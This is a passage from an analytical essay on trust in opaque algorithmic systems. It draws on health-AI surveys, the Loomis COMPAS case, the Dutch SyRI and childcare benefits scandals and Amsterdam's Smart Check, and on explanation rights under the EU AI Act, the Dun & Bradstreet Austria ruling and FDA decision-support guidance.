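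Young adults show the gap most clearly. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, 88 percent had used a chatbot and 49 percent opposed the NHS using AI in clinical decisions. Among those aged 65 and over, 46 percent had used one and 36 percent were opposed. But the two questions are about different things. A student who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, ask again or go to a doctor, while she has much less control over a program that her hospital has bought.

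*Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports a survey of 335 American health professionals. Of these, 62.7 percent used language models or planned to, but 66.6 percent had no confidence in the existing oversight of AI. The respondents came from a mailing list about innovation in health, so the average doctor probably uses these models less.

People may also be poor at predicting how they would react to a real encounter with AI. In the King's survey, 8 percent of people said that a GP or other health professional had used a chatbot during a consultation with them, and 54 percent of this group had been comfortable with it. Among everyone else, only 24 percent thought they would be. The experience may have reassured people, or doctors may mention the chatbot mainly to patients they think won't mind. The first group had only 171 people, and they were not randomly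 assigned to it.

Trust in AI also depends on the alternative. In the King's survey, 58 percent of respondents said they would trust a doctor more than an AI to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. This fell to 45 percent when the question described the doctor as being at the end of a long and busy shift, although the AI was equally opaque in both versions. Opacity may be a minor drawback for a patient who would otherwise wait three weeks to see anyone.

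People can sincerely distrust AI and still use it. They may have no better option, and may resent using it. They may also use it carefully and check what it tells them, which is sensible with a source that is often right and sometimes badly wrong. These surveys mostly didn't measure whether distrust changes how people use AI.

More trust is not always better, because its effect depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that doctors are right about 80 of every 100 patients with some complaint and a chatbot is right about 70. If 30 percent of patients follow the chatbot and the rest see a doctor, 77 in 100 get the right answer. If a campaign to build trust raises the share who follow the chatbot to 60 percent, only 74 do. With an equally opaque chatbot that is right about 90 of every 100, the same campaign would raise the number who get the right answer from 83 to 86.

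Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that persuasive explanations can make lay people more likely to trust an AI's verdict whether or not it is correct. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that good explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. It presents this as a point in favour of explanations, but a patient has reason to worry, because she is better off when people stop trusting a system that keeps making mistakes.

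Misplaced trust could already be doing some harm. In the King's survey, 21 percent of the people who had asked a chatbot for health advice said they had at some point decided against seeing a professional because of its answer. Some of them surely had nothing wrong with them and saved a doctor's time. Others may have needed treatment, but the survey doesn't show how many.

University of Cambridge (2026), commenting on the National Commission's final report, argues that publicity telling people AI is safe won't create public confidence, but that good experiences of it in their own care might. That seems right, though patients can't always tell whether an experience was good. If a program wrongly clears a patient's X-ray, she goes home relieved and may well say in the next survey that she trusts it.

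## Court rulings, public scandals and legal duties to explain

Court cases and scandals show what some people did after an opaque decision went against them, rather than how people say in surveys they would feel about one. Someone who accepts an unexplained score doesn't sue, so these cases can't show how common distrust is. But they reveal what people objected to, which often included other things besides the lack of reasons.

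### A secret score at a sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with his scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin criticises. Loomis scored high on all three scales: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone should be imprisoned or how severe a sentence should be. The judge cited them anyway when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

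Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't challenge a score whose formula he wasn't allowed to see. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). They noted that Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could have corrected a wrong answer, but he couldn't find out how much any answer counted toward the scores.

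COMPAS was opaque because its formula was secret. Experts had designed it by hand, so a court order to publish the formula would have removed most of the opacity. Without one, the judges knew as little as Loomis did about how it worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers to explain COMPAS and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

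The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide how long a sentence should be, whether to imprison someone, or, as the deciding factor, whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Any report that includes them must also warn the judge that

- the company keeps the weights secret,
- nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population,
- some studies suggest that it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and
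- such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

All of this information describes the tool in general, so it gives a judge reason to be wary of a score of 9 out of 10 but no way to tell whether that particular score is wrong.

The risk scores also overlapped with the sentencing judge's other evidence, a problem that a published formula might not have solved. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk scores. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge replied that the scores had only corroborated the other findings, and the Supreme Court accepted that "other independent factors" supported the decision. But the scores rest largely on criminal history, according to a Northpointe guide cited in the court's own opinion. A judge who counts 12 arrests and then a score that already reflects them is treating one piece of evidence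 as two. This is signal dependence neglect, and the list of 21 answers was enough to reveal the overlap.

Much of the public argument about COMPAS also concerned bias, which outsiders could investigate without knowing the formula. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests in Broward County and reported that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Abrahamson's opinion cites another study, in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

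The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog. The case shows that a secret score can provoke a serious legal challenge, but the Wisconsin ruling contains no measure of public confidence in sentencing, so it is not evidence that the score made the public trust courts less.

### Two Dutch fraud hunts

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for "system risk indication", to combine personal data from many sources and predict who was likely to commit tax or benefits fraud. On 5 February 2020, a court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was secret (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)).

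Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government refused to give the court meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions, and that the court didn't accept that the risk model had to stay hidden. People under suspicion could hardly challenge an investigation without knowing what had prompted it. The University of Antwerp describes SyRI as machine learning, but outsiders could not confirm this because the model was hidden. The government could have disclosed far more than it did, whatever kind of model it was.

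The ruling was about privacy, though, and secrecy mattered because nobody could judge whether such a large intrusion was justified without knowing what the government did with the data. Publishing the formula would have answered that question, but many people would still have objected to the state pooling their records. Privacy First, a campaign group that took part in the lawsuit, says pressure from the case had led several cities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019. The government didn't appeal the ruling.

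The childcare benefits affair involved a different system and did far more damage. Over many years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay whole years of benefits because of small mistakes. A risk-scoring model helped select applications for checks, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer, and some received files with page after page blacked out. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

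Opacity made this worse, because a parent who doesn't know what she is accused of can't correct a mistake. A readable model would also have exposed the use of nationality sooner. But officials demanded the money back and withheld the files, and they could have done both with a model that everyone understood. Even if polls showed that Dutch people trusted their government less afterwards, it would be hard to attribute the fall to an algorithm, because families had also lost their savings, a government had resigned and a pandemic was under way.

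### An explainable model that Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam screened welfare applications with Smart Check, which came close to being a model that people could read and inspect. A city could avoid trouble this way if secrecy and complexity were the main causes of distrust.

Caseworkers normally look for applications with possible mistakes and pass them to an investigator. Smart Check was meant to help with this first step. According to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, flagged applications were not automatically rejected, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of additive model. The City of Amsterdam stated in a public register that the tool would show which data had led to a flag. The city hoped to investigate fewer people unnecessarily, and ran a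 pilot on real applications from April to July 2023.

The model was biased in early tests, so the city revised it. Some bias remained in the pilot, including against women, and the city scrapped the project, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund of reporting by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city had found that the system was still neither fair nor effective.

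A readable model can be unfair. Suppose irregular income adds two points to an application's score, a recent change of address adds one, and the model flags anyone with three. Both rules would look sensible to a caseworker, but if honest women in the city change jobs and homes more often than honest men, the model will wrongly flag more women. Reading the rules doesn't reveal this, so someone has to count how many women and men the model flags and how many of them had done nothing wrong. The same count would work for a deep network.

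Smart Check is therefore a problem for claim 6 of the argument, that interpretable models will improve decisions and trust. The model was interpretable, but the city still judged its decisions not good enough. It is unknown whether openness improved trust, since the published results concern bias and performance. Openness did help outsiders check the city's work. In response to a records request, officials gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had treated real applicants. Residents might trust a city more for admitting a failure, or they might only remember that its algorithm was biased.

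These cases show the effects of what Müller calls shallow opacity, which an institution could end by disclosing its reasons. None of them is good evidence about deep learning. COMPAS was a hand-built formula, Smart Check was an additive model, and the scandals over the two Dutch fraud systems did not arise from a neural network having too many weights for anyone to understand.

### Who now has a right to what

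Lawmakers and courts have responded with rules that cover deep networks as well as simple formulas.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, as the EU's top court read it in 2025 | Automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Already in force | The person affected |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | "High-risk" AI systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices | The bank or hospital that uses the system |
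| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The same systems | The same dates | The staff who oversee the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most listed high-risk uses, such as credit | 2 August 2026 | The person affected |
| US guidance on decision support | Software that makes recommendations to clinicians | Current version of January 2026 | The clinician |

The two later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Articles 13 and 14 a few days before they were due to apply in August 2026. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date.

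The postponement doesn't mention the chapter of the Act that contains Article 86, so the general date in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* should apply to it. However, the provisions classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a bank might argue that until then no system counts as high-risk and nobody can use the Article 86 right.

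### What a bank could tell an applicant

The 2025 ruling arose after an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also showed her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

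In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman assessed by a credit agency had "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A mathematical formula or a full list of steps isn't enough, because she couldn't follow it, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whose sentencing court considered a risk score, had no such right, and neither he nor the judges who ruled on his case saw how the score weighted its inputs.

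Legal duties to explain rest on the theory that people need reasons to contest a decision. They should be able to spot a mistake and argue back, even if they dislike the decision or distrust the company. Where secrets are involved, people have to trust a court or regulator to examine the secrets on their behalf, and British surveys suggest that most people want a regulator with such powers.

The court also suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it suits a deep network because a bank can produce one without understanding the network, by changing one fact and running the network again.

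Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 70 percent, and its network gives an applicant 64 percent.

| Change to the application | New estimate |
|---|---|
| No missed payments instead of two | 73% |
| A loan of €7,000 instead of €10,000 | 71% |
| An address in another district | 75% |

Each row is an exact fact about the network, so it is safer than a list of important features from a separate method, which may not accurately reflect how the network works. The first row could help the applicant correct her record if the missed payments belong to someone with a similar name. The second row shows her how to get a loan.

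But the bank chooses which rows to show. If it gives her only the first two, she may learn from a list of data that the bank used her address, but not that she would have got the loan if she lived elsewhere. She would most want to challenge that fact, and the bank may be especially reluctant to discuss it. A regulator could require banks to test every input, or run the network on its own. Even the full table wouldn't justify holding people in her district to a higher standard, so the bank would still have to give her a justification.

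Counterfactuals could also help a loan officer who makes the final decision. Suppose she knows that the applicant missed both payments while in intensive care. The counterfactual shows her that the missed payments made the difference, so she has a good reason to approve the loan. Counterfactuals are one of the few kinds of explanation that directly answer premise 3, because they show how the output changes when the expert corrects for information the network lacks.

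The data protection right covers fully automated decisions, although an earlier ruling by the same court extended it to credit scores that a lender relies on heavily. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part. The lender must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

If the loan officer weighed the score against other facts, she can say so. If she simply followed the network's recommendation, she can truthfully say only that the score was too low, which explains little. The duty to explain could therefore discourage officers from following scores blindly, but it could also encourage them to invent reasons afterwards, which applicants would find hard to tell from real ones.

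A right that takes years to enforce may do little for trust. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The EU court ruled more than five years later and sent the case back to Vienna.

### What a hospital could tell a radiologist

Article 86 covers uses on the Act's own list, such as credit. An X-ray classifier is high-risk because it is a medical device, so the article doesn't help the patient whose X-ray scored 0.87. The patient may have rights under medical law, but under these three articles the explanation goes to the hospital and its staff.

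Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's accuracy and when it may fail. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to overrule it. Neither article requires developers to explain fully why the network produced a particular score.

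The developer could supply the classifier's test accuracy, calibration and known weak spots, and add a heat map. All of this is feasible for a deep network. A radiologist about to use the tool on a child, for example, would benefit from knowing that the training images came only from adults.

Barot says an overseer has to both understand an output and evaluate whether it is right. Good instructions can provide what is needed to understand it, such as the scale and what score counts as serious. But Barot points out that checking a bare number may require redoing the reasoning that produced it, so even rejecting obvious errors can be unrealistic. With equally thorough instructions, a tool that marks spots on an X-ray and one that only predicts five-year survival might both meet the legal requirements on paper, though the radiologist can properly oversee only the first.

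Practice may help her more than extra documents. Barot describes an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people studied selected examples, including some where a model was confident and right and others where it was confident and wrong. They became better at deciding when to leave an answer to the model. The task was answering questions about short texts, so radiologists might benefit less, but a hospital could easily build similar training from old X-rays with known diagnoses, without having to explain the network. Warning staff about automation bias probably won't be enough on its own, given how often the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan followed faulty advice.

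### When American clinicians can check for themselves

Since 2016, American law has instead exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists four conditions for the exemption. One is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Developers can still sell software that doesn't meet this condition, but it remains a device under the agency's oversight.

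The idea seems to be that somebody has to be able to check the software. The agency needn't check it if the clinician can, but otherwise patients have to depend on the agency's review. This fits the view that a track record can replace reasons, as long as someone competent examines the record.

No explanation would exempt the X-ray classifier, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images. Sepsis alerts are not exempt either, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. Software that predicts heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can avoid enforcement unless it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) confirms that a language model may qualify for exemption if it enables independent review.

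The agency recommends that developers meet the condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how well it performed in tests. This applies however complex or secret the software is. Most of this is again knowledge about the tool. The agency also recommends showing facts about the individual patient, including which data are missing, and says that seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient helps clinicians.

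A hospital could meet much of this with a language model that recommends cancer drugs. One of the agency's examples is software that ranks drugs using a database of clinical studies and shows the doctor which studies best match her patient. A language model could do the same. The doctor could read the studies and notice that they excluded people with kidney disease, which her patient has. This check would work even if the model had ranked the drugs for reasons other than those studies.

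A model can cite three good studies in favour of a drug and leave out two against it. The doctor can check the studies it cites, but to find the missing ones she has to know the field or search it herself. The condition also has a drawback when the software is better than she is, because her patients may do worse if she refuses to rely primarily on it, unless she can tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

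The guidance doesn't require developers to show that clinicians can independently review the software's recommendations. It says some developers may need to test how people use their software, but officials said in March 2026 that they had no specific recommendations on what testing would demonstrate independent review. The revised guidance also lets more products reach the market without the agency's prior review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), so more depends on clinicians noticing mistakes. In a simple, direct test, a developer could give clinicians 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and count how many of the ten wrong ones and the 90 correct ones they reject.
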